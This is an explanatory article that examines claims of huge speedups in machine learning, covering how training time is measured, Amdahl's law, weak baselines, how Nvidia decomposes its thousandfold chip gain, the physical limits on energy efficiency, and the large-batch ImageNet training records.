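# Claims that machine learning can be sped up a thousandfold or a millionfold

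## How a speedup in machine learning is measured

In machine learning, a computer adjusts a program until it performs well on examples, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote for the task. Most of today's systems are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Training a network means finding good values for its parameters, the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic. A large network has hundreds of billions of parameters, so training takes a great deal of computing. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the first stage of training for the company's language model Beam used 6,144 Nvidia chips for 21.9 days.

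Companies, researchers and forecasters often claim that machine learning has become, or will become, thousands of times faster. The chip maker Nvidia has claimed a millionfold gain every decade. Some of these figures compare training times, while others compare prices or arithmetic per second, and a reader who treats them all as the same measure can be wrong by several orders of magnitude. Strictly, a speedup is the old time to reach a stated result divided by the new time to reach the same result. The baseline is the system, settings and task that supply the old time. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding what counts as the same result and in choosing the baseline.

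### What training involves

At each step of training, the computer runs a batch of examples, say 4,000 labelled photographs, through the network and scores how wrong the answers are. It then calculates, for every parameter, in which direction and how strongly a small change would reduce the error. That list is the gradient, and shifting all the parameters a little way along it is a gradient step. The computer then repeats the process with the next batch. One pass through all the examples is an epoch, and training continues until the network reaches a target, such as a given share of correct answers on photographs it has not trained on.

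*MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) gives figures for one such task. A consortium of companies and universities runs MLPerf, a set of standard contests for training speed. In its image task, a network called ResNet-50 learns from 1.28 million photographs and must label 74.9% of the test photographs correctly on its first guess. With batches of about 4,000 images, it reaches that target in about 64 epochs, or roughly 20,000 steps. With batches of 16,000, it can need more than 80 epochs, which is only about 6,300 steps but takes 30% more arithmetic. Bigger batches let more chips work at once, so the extra arithmetic is often worthwhile. The trade-off worsens as batches grow, and beyond what researchers call the critical batch size, extra examples save few steps and waste a lot of compute.

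The target matters because it is easy to make each step faster and end up with a worse network. For instance, storing numbers with fewer bits speeds up the arithmetic. But Mattson and colleagues point out that the accuracy of a lower-precision run may not fall behind that of a higher-precision run until after tens of epochs, and with some number formats it never catches up. Someone who timed a single epoch would report the speedup and miss the lost accuracy. Timing the entire run up to a fixed quality avoids this problem. *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (2018) calls this measure time-to-accuracy, and requires that the target be close to the best known accuracy and that the test data be new to the network.

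Two runs with identical settings can need different numbers of epochs, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random. This variation makes a 5% improvement hard to establish, but it can't explain a factor of a thousand.

### The training-time identity

The time a training run takes follows from four quantities:

**T = C / (N × P × U)**

T is the training time. C is the number of arithmetic operations needed to reach the target, in FLOP (operations on floating-point numbers, the format computers use for fractions). N is the number of chips, and P is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second. U is utilisation, the share of that peak speed that the run achieves.

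Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, works through an example in its methods page *Estimation*. OpenAI's ImageGPT took about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, which has a peak of 125 trillion FLOP per second. Assuming 30% utilisation, the total computation C is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. One V100 would have needed 2,500 days, or almost seven years. With 2,500 V100s, the job would take a day if utilisation stayed at 30%, but it usually drops slightly.

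When the hardware is unknown, C can come from the model instead. The usual approximation for language models, which *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) sets out, is

**C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens per batch × steps**

where a token is a word or a fragment of one. The six comes from two operations per parameter to produce an output and about four more to compute the gradient. Beam uses only 23.4 billion of its 501 billion parameters for any one token, and the first stage of its training covered 23.8 trillion tokens, so its C was around 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, some 400 times that of ImageGPT.

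Any real speedup must change at least one of the four quantities. Better algorithms lower C, better chips raise P, and parallel training raises N. The gains multiply, so a tenfold improvement in each of these three cuts the time by a factor of a thousand.

Utilisation (U) is the only factor with an obvious ceiling, since it cannot exceed 100%. Epoch AI puts the typical range for large runs at 30–50%. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38–43% for Meta's Llama 3.1, while *EngGPT2* (2026) gives an average of about 21% for the main phase of a much smaller project and 8% for a later phase. Beam ran at 21% when it was running steadily. Raising utilisation to 100% could therefore make a run at 21% about five times faster, and one at 8% about twelve times faster.

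P also needs care. A chip's peak depends on how many bits each number takes up, so comparing an old chip at 32 bits with a new one at 4 bits combines the change in chip with the change in precision. A chip may also be unable to reach its advertised peak. *LLMQ*, a 2025 paper on training with consumer graphics cards, reports that Nvidia's L40S managed about 270 trillion FLOP per second on a large matrix multiplication, against an advertised 362 trillion. The paper also reports that another card slightly beat its specification.

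The factors are also not independent. Using more chips usually means bigger batches, which raise C, and more time spent passing data between chips, which lowers U. Using fewer bits raises P but can also raise C or prevent training from reaching the target. Multiplying the best case for each factor will therefore overstate the speedup.

More computing power does not necessarily shorten training, and so far developers have mostly used it for bigger jobs. Epoch AI found that in the largest training runs since 2018, speed per chip rose by a factor of 1.41 a year and the number of chips by a factor of 1.69. At those rates, a job of fixed size would have taken less than half as long each year as the year before. Instead, the length of training runs grew by a factor of 1.53 a year, because the jobs grew faster than the computing power.

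### Putting a number on better algorithms

Gains in N and P are fairly easy to count. Gains in C are harder, because a new method usually comes with a different model, different data and a different score. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses a measure called the compute-equivalent gain. Researchers train a model the old way with compute C, then apply the new method at the same C and get a better score. They then estimate C′, the compute that the old method would need to match that score. The gain is C′/C.

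One of their cases is Toolformer, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters that learned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on several tests, though GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. The gain on those tests was therefore more than 20-fold.

The measured gain depends on the test as well as the method. For InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI tuned on human examples and preferences, Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of over 3,900 on following instructions, but none on many other language tests. The estimates also exclude running costs. Having a model write 100 solutions and a checker pick the best gave a gain above 26 on a mathematics test, but each answer cost about 200 times as much to produce. The team ran no experiments of its own and expresses little confidence in any single estimate.

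A compute-equivalent gain becomes a speedup only when developers use the new method to reach the old score with less compute, on the same hardware at the same utilisation. More often, they use the same amount of compute and get a better score.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a job takes 100 hours and a new device does 90 hours of that work a thousand times faster. Those 90 hours shrink to about five minutes. The other ten hours don't change, so the whole job now takes 10.09 hours, a 9.9-fold speedup.

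The general rule goes back to the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who presented the argument in 1967. If a share p of the original time gets faster by a factor s, then

**overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)**

As s grows without limit, the speedup approaches 1/(1 − p). The part that nobody accelerated sets the cap.

| Share of the job left untouched | Overall speedup if the rest runs 1,000 times faster | Overall speedup if the rest runs 1,000,000 times faster |
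|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 999 |
| 0.01% | 909 | 9,901 |

To make a whole run a thousand times faster, the work that isn't sped up must account for less than 0.1% of the original running time, even if everything else took no time at all. On a 22-day run, 0.1% is about half an hour. Loading data, saving progress, moving results between chips and restarting after a failure would all have to fit within that half hour.

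The law applies to projects as well as to programs. Beam's first stage took 21.9 days. The reinforcement learning stage that followed, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its successes, took about four weeks. If a chip had cut the first stage to zero, the two stages would have taken 28 days instead of 50, a speedup of 1.8. This calculation leaves out the other work of making a model, such as preparing the data.

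Amdahl's law assumes that the amount of work stays fixed. A developer can get around the law by giving a faster machine a bigger problem to keep it busy. This is a reasonable use of hardware, but it produces a bigger model in the same time, so it is not a speedup under the definition.

### Price, throughput and inference

Buying ten times as many chips may cut training time by a factor of nearly ten, but the total cost and energy use stay about the same. Cost and energy efficiency also improve at their own rates. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2025), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, estimates that chip performance at 16 bits grows by 43% a year, the cost of a given level of performance falls by 30% a year, and energy efficiency improves by 40% a year. Although these figures are similar, the measures are not interchangeable, because a device can be very energy-efficient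 and still be slow.

Throughput is the amount of work finished per second, and latency is the time one piece of work takes from start to finish. A data centre that trains a thousand small models in parallel has a thousand times the throughput of a single machine, but each model takes just as long to train. For one large training run, latency is the measure that matters, because each gradient step needs the parameters that the previous step produced.

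The most common confusion is between training a model and inference, which is running a model that is already trained. A chatbot does inference when it answers a question, and this doesn't change its parameters. Inference has become much cheaper. Stanford HAI compares the prices of models that match GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. That level of performance cost $20.00 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024, a more than 280-fold fall in 23 months (Stanford HAI gives the interval as about 18 months).

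A price can fall because a smaller model does the same job, because chips got cheaper, because the seller serves more customers with each chip, or because competition reduced the profit margin. The model that cost $0.07 may have taken more compute to train than the one it undercut, so the drop in price doesn't measure faster learning.

The figure also depends on its starting date. In Epoch AI's price data, GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $2.00 in March 2023 and scored above the exam threshold that Stanford used. Measured from then, four months after Stanford's starting date, the price fell about 29-fold. Across six tests, the price of a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the level.

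Training and inference now overlap somewhat, because in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own attempts, and producing those attempts is inference. During the reinforcement learning stage of Beam's training, Reflection AI used between 3.9 and 5.4 chips to run the model for each chip that updated it. Faster inference therefore shortens this kind of training, within the limits of Amdahl's law.

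### How a weak baseline makes a large ratio

A speedup is the time the old method takes divided by the time the new one takes. It can be large because the new method is fast or because the old one was slower than it needed to be. The second is much easier to achieve and usually involves no dishonesty, since researchers typically spend far more time tuning their own method than the one they compare it with.

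The classic case dates from when scientists began moving their programs from ordinary processors (CPUs) to graphics processors (GPUs). Published speedups ranged from 10-fold to 1,000-fold. *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2010) compared an Intel Core i7-960 CPU with an Nvidia GTX280 GPU on 14 kernels, small programs that each perform one operation, such as a matrix multiplication or a sort. It used versions that were well tuned for each chip. On average, the GPU was 2.5 times faster. Only one kernel, which detects collisions between objects, ran more than ten times faster on the GPU, and two ran faster on the CPU.

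| Kernel | Earlier published claim | Result of Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid simulation (lattice Boltzmann method) | 114× | 5× |
| Option pricing by random sampling | 50× | 1.8× |
| Sparse matrix times vector | 50× | 1.9× |
| Fast Fourier transform | 40× | 3× |
| Histogram | 40× | 1.8× |

The earlier studies used other chips, so tuning does not account for the entire gap. But Lee and colleagues note that many of them compared optimised GPU code with unoptimised CPU code, and that comparing a powerful GPU with a laptop processor is not sensible either. The specifications already gave reason to doubt a 114-fold gain in fluid simulation. The GTX280 could read memory 4.7 times as fast as the Intel chip, and memory speed is the bottleneck in that task, so one would expect a gain of about fivefold.

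All of the paper's authors worked for Intel, which sold the CPU, so there is good reason to read it with suspicion. But they left out the time it takes to move data to and from the graphics card, an omission that favours the GPU. The 2.5 figure is also a poor guide to GPUs today, which have circuits built for neural networks. The paper's lasting result is that a 50-fold claim can shrink to 2-fold once somebody puts equal effort into both sides.

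The same problem turned up in machine learning fourteen years later. Physicists simulate fluids by solving partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as pressure and velocity change over space and time. Standard numerical methods are reliable but slow, so many researchers have trained neural networks to approximate solutions faster. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, collected every paper of this kind they could find and checked the comparisons against two rules. The methods must have equal accuracy or equal running time, and the standard method must be an efficient one for that equation. Of the 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard method, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule.

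The accuracy rule matters because a standard solver is much faster, but less accurate, on a coarse grid than on a fine one. Without the rule, switching to a coarser grid could count as a speedup of orders of magnitude. In one heavily cited paper, a neural network was 1,000 times faster than a solver on a 64 × 64 grid. McGreivy and Hakim replaced the baseline with a different solver on a 7 × 7 grid, and the advantage dropped to sevenfold. They redid ten results in this way, and the standard method outperformed the neural network in seven of them. In one of those seven, a claimed thousandfold speedup became a tenfold slowdown.

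In the review, papers with fair baselines also tended to report smaller gains, so a very large speedup, such as a thousandfold one, is some evidence of a weak baseline. The review covers only fluid equations, and two people made all the judgements, so the 79% figure can't be assumed to hold for machine learning in general. The speedups are also for inference only and exclude the computation needed to train the network and generate its training data.

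### Five questions for any claimed speedup

1. What did someone time? It could be a full training run to a fixed target, a single operation, or the running of a finished model. Sometimes nobody timed anything, and the number is a price or a peak speed from a specification sheet.
2. What is the baseline? It should reach the same result, at the same accuracy, and someone should have put real effort into making it fast.
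3. Did anyone measure the gain, or is it a projection? A simulation of a chip that does not exist yet is a projection, however detailed.
4. How much of the whole job does the gain cover? Amdahl's law turns the answer into a ceiling.
5. Can the gain happen again? Going from 32 bits per number to 4 is an eightfold reduction, and there are not many bits left to remove after that. Raising utilisation from 20% to 100% works exactly once.

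## Nvidia's chip that became a thousand times faster in ten years

At a conference of chip designers in August 2023, Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally showed a chart of the company's graphics processors over ten years. The chart, in Dally's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), runs from the K20X of 2012, with a peak speed of 3.94 trillion operations per second, to the H100, at 4,000 trillion, a ratio of just over 1,000. In the training-time identity, this is a claim about P alone, and nobody had timed a training run to get it.

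Journalists call the trend Huang's Law, after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang. The name imitates Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. According to The Chip Letter, a newsletter about chips, Huang first spoke of "a new law" in 2018, when he said that Nvidia's GPUs had made simulations of molecules run 25 times faster in five years. In 2020 the *Wall Street Journal* reported a 317-fold gain since 2012, using data from Dally. That figure is the peak speed of Nvidia's A100 chip, 1,248 trillion operations per second, divided by that of the K20X, so by then the law described speeds on specification sheets rather than the running times of programs.

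### Where the factor of 1,000 comes from

Dally splits the gain into four factors. A year later, he updated them for the B200 in *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024). The B200 has a peak of 20,000 trillion operations per second, about 5,000 times that of the K20X from twelve years earlier.

| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Number representation | 16 | 32 |
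| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Die size | – | 2 |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 |

Energy efficiency rose less than speed, by a factor of 1,250, because a B200 at full speed draws roughly four times as much power as a K20X.

The largest factor comes from storing each number in fewer bits. The K20X worked in FP32, a format with one bit for the sign, 8 bits for the exponent (which sets the rough size of the number) and 23 bits for its digits. As in long multiplication on paper, a multiplication circuit combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other and adds up the partial results. The work therefore grows with the square of the number of bits, so halving the bits cuts the energy to about a quarter.

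Dally's slides include measurements that support this, for chips made with an older process. Multiplying two 32-bit whole numbers takes 3.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while multiplying two 8-bit whole numbers takes 0.2. That is a 15.5-fold saving, close to the 16-fold saving the square rule predicts. For floating-point numbers, going from 32 bits to 16 cuts the energy of a multiplication from 3.7 to 1.1 picojoules and shrinks the circuit to about a fifth of its area, so more circuits fit on a chip. Additions save less, because the energy they use grows roughly in proportion to the number of bits.

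Neural networks can tolerate less precise numbers because many of their calculations come out just as well with them. StatNano (2023) notes that the H100 uses two 8-bit formats, one with more accuracy and one with more range, and that the difficulty is in choosing between them.

A 4-bit number can have only 16 values. Nvidia's format for the B200, NVFP4, makes up for some of the lost precision by giving every group of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor, which brings the total to 4.5 bits per number. Nvidia also clips the few largest numbers to a lower maximum, so that the 16 values can be closer together where most of the numbers are. Dally (2026) said in a lecture in Singapore, part of the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, that clipping makes 4 bits almost as good as 6. Going from 8 bits to 4 doubles the B200's peak speed, from 10,000 trillion operations per second to 20,000 trillion,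 whereas the square rule would predict another fourfold gain.

The second factor is complex instructions, which reduce overhead. Before a chip can multiply anything, it must fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. Dally estimates that these steps use about 30 picojoules, while one 16-bit multiplication and addition uses 1.5. A chip that does only one multiplication and addition per instruction therefore uses 95% of its energy on preparation.

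In 2017 Nvidia added an instruction that multiplies two 4 × 4 grids of numbers and adds the result to a third. The 64 multiplications and 64 additions take 110 picojoules, and the chip uses the 30 picojoules of overhead only once for all of them. On these figures the energy per operation falls from about 15.8 picojoules to 1.1, a 14-fold reduction. Nvidia markets the circuits that do this as tensor cores.

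Better manufacturing accounted for only a factor of 2.5 in the thousandfold speedup. The number in the label of Nvidia's process fell more than fivefold, from "28 nanometres" to "5 nanometres", but in the Singapore lecture Dally called these numbers "a little bit made up". The spacing between wires, which he considers the dimension that matters, shrank slightly less than threefold between the 28-nanometre process and the B200's 4-nanometre process.

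Sparsity is the practice of skipping multiplications by zero. Many weights (the parameters that multiply a network's inputs) end up close to zero after training, so a developer can set them to exactly zero with little or no loss of accuracy. This requires a little more training so that the remaining weights can compensate. Nvidia's hardware can skip the zeros only if there are at least two in every group of four weights. The chip then stores the other two weights and their positions, and does half the multiplications.

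The extra factor of two for the B200 has the simplest explanation. Nvidia makes each B200 by joining two dies (pieces of silicon), each as large as the manufacturing equipment allows, and sells the pair as one GPU. Dally said that Nvidia "kind of cheated a little bit" here and that the gain per die is 2,500-fold.

### The same two chips at the same precision

*Heeding Huang's Law*, Merritt's article on Nvidia's blog, describes the thousandfold gain as one in "single GPU performance on AI inference". The vertical axis of Dally's chart is in 8-bit operations, but the K20X's 3.94 trillion are 32-bit operations. The H100's 4,000 trillion are 8-bit operations on a network with the required pattern of zeros (sparsity). Without sparsity, its 8-bit peak, called the dense rate, is 2,000 trillion.

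The H100's dense 16-bit peak is lower still, at 989 trillion operations per second. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use this figure for their calculations in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. For ordinary FP32 arithmetic, the peak is about 67 trillion. The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 1000x Improvement in Single GPU Performance on AI Inference* gives "up to 68 teraFLOPS" for the H100 without naming the format, but only FP32 fits that figure.

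| What the H100 does | Peak (trillion operations per second) | Ratio to the K20X in FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 4,000 | 1,015 |
| 8-bit, dense | 2,000 | 508 |
| 16-bit, dense | 989 | 251 |
| FP32 | 67 | 17 |

The last row is the only one that holds the precision constant. It somewhat understates the H100's speed on neural networks, because ordinary FP32 arithmetic bypasses the tensor cores, which are designed for neural networks and provide much of the chip's computing capacity. Someone who trained a network in FP32 in 2012 and switched to 16 bits by 2023 got a peak speed about 250 times higher, which seems the best single figure for training.

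The 17-fold figure agrees with broader data. Rahman found in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that the speed of 16-bit arithmetic across many chips grew by 36% a year, or about 22-fold over ten years, before counting the extra gains from tensor cores and special formats. The Chip Letter quotes a later version of the same series at 32% a year, or 16-fold over ten years.

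### What training gains

A higher peak speed shortens training only if the training run can use it. Sparsity is the clearest example of a speedup that training runs usually can't use. The method starts from a trained network, because nobody knows which weights will end up near zero until training has been going for some time. Training a model from scratch in the ordinary way therefore runs at the dense rate.

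Using fewer bits is only a partial gain, because of the accuracy problem that Mattson and colleagues described. Ho and colleagues note that training can work at 8 bits, and that by 2023 several groups had proposed ways to train at 4. In 2024, Nvidia still quoted training speed at 8 bits and inference speed at 4. Dally's slides from that year list a rack of 72 Blackwell chips (the B200's generation) at 720,000 trillion operations per second for training and 1.4 million trillion for inference. That is 10,000 trillion per chip for training, which matches the 8-bit rate, and about twice as much for inference, which matches the 4-bit rate.

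In the same slides, Nvidia claims "4X Training" and "30X Inference" for the B200, presumably compared with the H100's generation. The claimed gain in training from one generation to the next is therefore less than a seventh of the gain in inference.

Dally also reported timed results from MLPerf, in which the H100 was up to 6.7 times faster than the first A100 entries from two and a half years earlier. The specified peak on his chart rose only 3.2-fold between the two chips. Software probably accounts for most of the difference, since better software alone made the A100 up to 2.5 times faster over the same period. If both maximum figures come from the same task, the new chip itself contributed a factor of about 2.7.

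Software can do this because a chip's first programs usually leave much of it idle, and tuning them puts more of it to use. In the Singapore lecture Dally gave a similar example from the H100, whose benchmark results improved by a factor of 2.5 to 3 in six months on the same hardware. He meant this as praise for Nvidia's programmers, which is fair, but it also means that comparing a new chip running mature software with an old chip's first results uses a weak baseline.

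### How memory limits a fast chip

A chip can only do arithmetic on numbers that have arrived from memory. The H100 can do 2,000 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second and read 3.4 trillion bytes per second, so a program has to do about 590 operations for every byte it reads to keep the arithmetic circuits busy.

When a language model with 50 billion one-byte parameters answers a single user, the chip must read every parameter to produce each token, and it uses each parameter for one multiplication and one addition. Reading the parameters takes 14.7 milliseconds, while the 100 billion arithmetic operations take 0.05 milliseconds. A new chip that did arithmetic a thousand times faster but had the same memory speed would still need 14.7 milliseconds per token.

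The usual remedy is to process many tokens at once, so that each parameter is read once and used many times. Each parameter takes two operations per token, so keeping the H100's arithmetic circuits busy takes about 300 tokens. Training uses thousands of tokens per batch, so memory speed mostly doesn't limit its large matrix multiplications. It still limits other steps, such as adding two long lists of numbers, which takes one operation for every two numbers read, however large the batch. As tensor cores make the multiplications faster, these other steps take up a growing share of the time and, by Amdahl's law, limit the overall speedup.

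Reading from memory also takes a lot of energy. In the measurements on Dally's slides, multiplying two FP32 numbers takes 3.7 picojoules, while fetching one FP32 number from memory outside the chip takes 640. Even fetching it from a small memory right next to the arithmetic circuits takes 5. Nearly all of the energy for fetching goes into moving the data along wires, so it depends mainly on how far the data travels.

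Nvidia has improved memory along with arithmetic. The B200 reads 8 trillion bytes per second from memory, 2.4 times as many as the H100, and its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic is 2.5 times as high. Shorter numbers also help, since a 4-bit parameter takes half as long to read as an 8-bit one. But faster memory is expensive. According to a May 2026 headline in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips.

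### Price, power and Nvidia's newest chips

The performance buyers get per dollar has improved much more slowly than Dally's chart would suggest. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of the AI chips sold each quarter grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still gives 49%. At that rate, a thousandfold gain takes about 17 years. Within the 2023 to 2025 period, performance per dollar barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips.

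Epoch AI measures performance as peak operations per second times the number of bits in each number. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers with half as many bits therefore scores the same, which removes much of the effect of changing formats. By this measure, Nvidia's GB300, another Blackwell chip, is about 200 times as fast as the P100 of 2016. It costs 5.5 times as much, so each dollar buys about 37 times the performance. On Dally's chart, the gain from the P100 to the B200 alone is more than 900-fold.

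The estimate has its own weaknesses because it relies on peak speeds from specification sheets and on many prices reconstructed from news reports and company statements. Google's chips look especially cheap because Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the Nvidia prices include Nvidia's profit.

In 2026, Epoch AI's *AI energy use* put the improvement in energy efficiency at 40% a year, the same rate Stanford HAI gave in 2025. That compounds to about 57-fold over twelve years. Dally's figure for the same length of time is 1,250-fold, but it includes the gain from moving from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers.

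Nvidia makes much larger claims for its newest systems. In *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt*, it claims that a rack of GB300 chips produces up to 50 times as much output per megawatt as the H100's generation when both run the language model DeepSeek-R1. For the next generation, Vera Rubin, it claims up to ten times Blackwell's output per megawatt on another model, Kimi K2. These figures are for inference, not training.

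The 50-fold figure has an independent basis, since Nvidia takes it from InferenceX, a benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis runs. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes the benchmark as vendor-neutral and reproducible. But Nvidia says "up to" 50-fold, which means the figure is the largest ratio between the two systems. A system can serve many users slowly or a few users quickly, and the ratio depends on where in that range one compares the systems. Answering each user quickly requires fast memory and fast links between chips, and Nvidia built the Blackwell racks with both in mind.

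Epoch AI has built an index of inference performance that counts memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Its *AI chips*, from November 2026, reports that capacity for agentic inference, in which models work through long tasks step by step, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Both figures include growth in the number of chips. Their ratio suggests that inference improved about 1.8 times as much as arithmetic alone would indicate. This supports Nvidia's argument that peak arithmetic understates its recent progress in inference, but a more typical correction is far smaller than 50-fold.

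### Which of these gains can happen again

Little further gain is available from complex instructions. Dally says that overhead on Nvidia's current chips uses about 11% as much energy as the arithmetic. Removing all of it would make the chips 1.11 times as efficient, compared with the factor of 12.5 that complex instructions contributed over the past decade.

Number formats can still shrink a little. In Singapore, Dally said that formats "quite a bit less than four bits" are possible, and that with clever coding a number can take up less than one bit on average. But storing such a compact number is different from calculating with it, and accuracy gets harder to keep with every bit removed. If developers did manage to use single-bit numbers, going from 4 bits to 1 would make chips 4 times faster if each halving doubles the speed, as the last one did, or 16 times faster if the square rule held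 in full. Both are smaller than the factor of 32 that Nvidia has already gained from shrinking its number formats.

Sparsity could give another factor of two if networks still worked with only one non-zero weight in four. Dally also hopes to skip zeros among the activations, the intermediate results that pass from one layer to the next. Die size offers less room for improvement because both halves of the B200 are already as big as the equipment can make them. A bigger GPU would mean joining more dies together, which is hard to distinguish from buying more chips. Manufacturing will keep improving, but it gave only a factor of three in twelve years, and Dally expects diminishing returns.

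In 2024 he forecast about another tenfold gain from better sparsity, number formats and data movement. He expects a further 10 to 100-fold from more efficient and more specialised models, but that gain would come from algorithms. Tenfold is a modest forecast from someone who sells chips, and it makes another thousandfold gain in a decade from the same sources look very unlikely. In 2026 he said, less precisely, that the easy gains "have been mined" and that there is still "room for a bunch of doublings".

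The Chip Letter cites a 2020 article in which the journalist Joel Hruska argued that chip makers were making the easiest improvements and would eventually run out of them. The newsletter accepts a weaker form of Huang's Law, in which machine-learning chips improve faster than Moore's law predicts but at a declining rate. This fits the evidence better than a thousandfold improvement every decade.

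### The physical limits

The deepest known limit on ordinary computing is Landauer's bound, which the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961. Erasing one bit of information must release at least

**E = k × T × ln 2**

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature (300 kelvin) this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Ho and colleagues print 4 × 10⁻²¹, which is the value without the ln 2, but the difference is trivial next to their other uncertainties.

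An H100 uses about 0.7 picojoules for each 16-bit operation, about 250 million times Landauer's bound for one bit. The room for improvement is smaller than that because one multiplication requires many transistors to switch, and each needs far more than the minimum energy to work reliably. Moving the results also takes energy.

Ho and colleagues estimated how much room these requirements leave for CMOS, the technology behind practically all of today's processors. They add up two costs for each operation:

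**energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (wire capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)**

The paper allows between 30 and 3,000 transistor switches for an ideal 4-bit operation, each using roughly 10 to 350 times the energy of Landauer's bound. The second term is the energy to charge the wires. Shorter wires and lower voltages both reduce it, and lowering the voltage helps most because the energy depends on the voltage squared. Today's chips run at about 0.7 volts, and according to the paper 0.1 to 0.6 volts is possible. Capacitance per metre, the charge that a metre of wire takes up per volt, has hardly changed since 2007.

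Nobody knows the right value for any of these quantities, so the team repeatedly drew random values from each range and looked at the spread of the results. The central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, which is about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule under the square rule. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹², which leaves room for about a 207-fold improvement from the base year of 2023. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, which gives a range from about 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

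The comparison holds precision fixed at 16 bits. Comparing the ideal chip's 4-bit operations with the H100's 16-bit operations would give a factor of 3,300 from the same paper.

Because chips have to get rid of their heat, a limit on efficiency is in practice a limit on speed. The H100 already draws 700 watts, and a chip with the same power budget can only be 200 times faster if each operation takes a 200th of the energy. If efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, it will reach the central estimate of the limit around 2039, the low end of the range around 2034, and the high end around 2044. At that rate, the remaining room for improvement would have shrunk from 207-fold to roughly 75-fold by 2026.

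These dates are rough. The true ceiling for training could be lower, because the estimate by Ho and colleagues covers mainly the wires inside the arithmetic circuits. It mostly omits the much longer wires to external memory, which use far more energy according to Dally's figures. Other kinds of hardware could exceed the ceiling. The estimate excludes analogue and optical devices, chips that calculate inside their memory, and reversible circuits, which recover most of their energy instead of turning it into heat.

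## Training an image classifier in about a minute instead of a day

Better chips raise P in the training-time identity. The other way to speed up training is to raise N, the number of chips. The clearest record of its effect comes from training ResNet-50 to sort photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories, a task MLPerf also uses. Between 2017 and 2019, the training time fell from 29 hours to 74.7 seconds, a factor of about 1,400. These are times for complete training runs, unlike the speeds on Dally's chart.

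The baseline and the first large reduction in training time both come from a 2017 Facebook paper, *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*. Goyal, Dollár and colleagues trained the network on 8 Nvidia P100 GPUs in 29 hours, and it labelled 76.4% of the test photographs correctly. On 256 P100s, training took one hour and accuracy was 76.3%. The team ran each setup five times, and the difference in accuracy is about as large as the variation between runs.

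Later that year, Akiba and Suzuki's *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD* (2017) cut the time to 15 minutes with 1,024 P100s. *Yet Another Accelerated SGD* (2019), by Yamazaki, Kasagi and colleagues at Fujitsu Laboratories, cut it to 74.7 seconds with 2,048 V100s, the successor to the P100.

| Run | GPUs | Batch size | Steps | Time | Accuracy | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues, baseline | 8 P100 | 256 | 450,000 | 29 hours | 76.4% | 232 |
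| Goyal and colleagues, large batch | 256 P100 | 8,192 | 14,000 | 1 hour | 76.3% | 256 |
| Akiba and Suzuki | 1,024 P100 | 32,768 | 3,500 | 15 minutes | 74.9% | 256 |
| Yamazaki and colleagues | 2,048 V100 | 81,920 | 1,440 | 74.7 seconds | 75.1% | 42 |

All four runs made 90 passes through the data. On the P100s, total chip time hardly changed, so the teams got their results sooner but saved nothing on hardware.

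### How much of the gain came from more chips

Fujitsu used 256 times as many GPUs as the 29-hour run. Yamazaki and colleagues measured 77% of the ideal throughput at 2,048 GPUs, so the extra chips made training about 197 times faster. The remaining factor of 7 came from a faster chip, 16-bit arithmetic and better software. Software can make a large difference even on the same chip. The Fujitsu paper lists an earlier run by Sony that used 3,456 V100s and still took two minutes.

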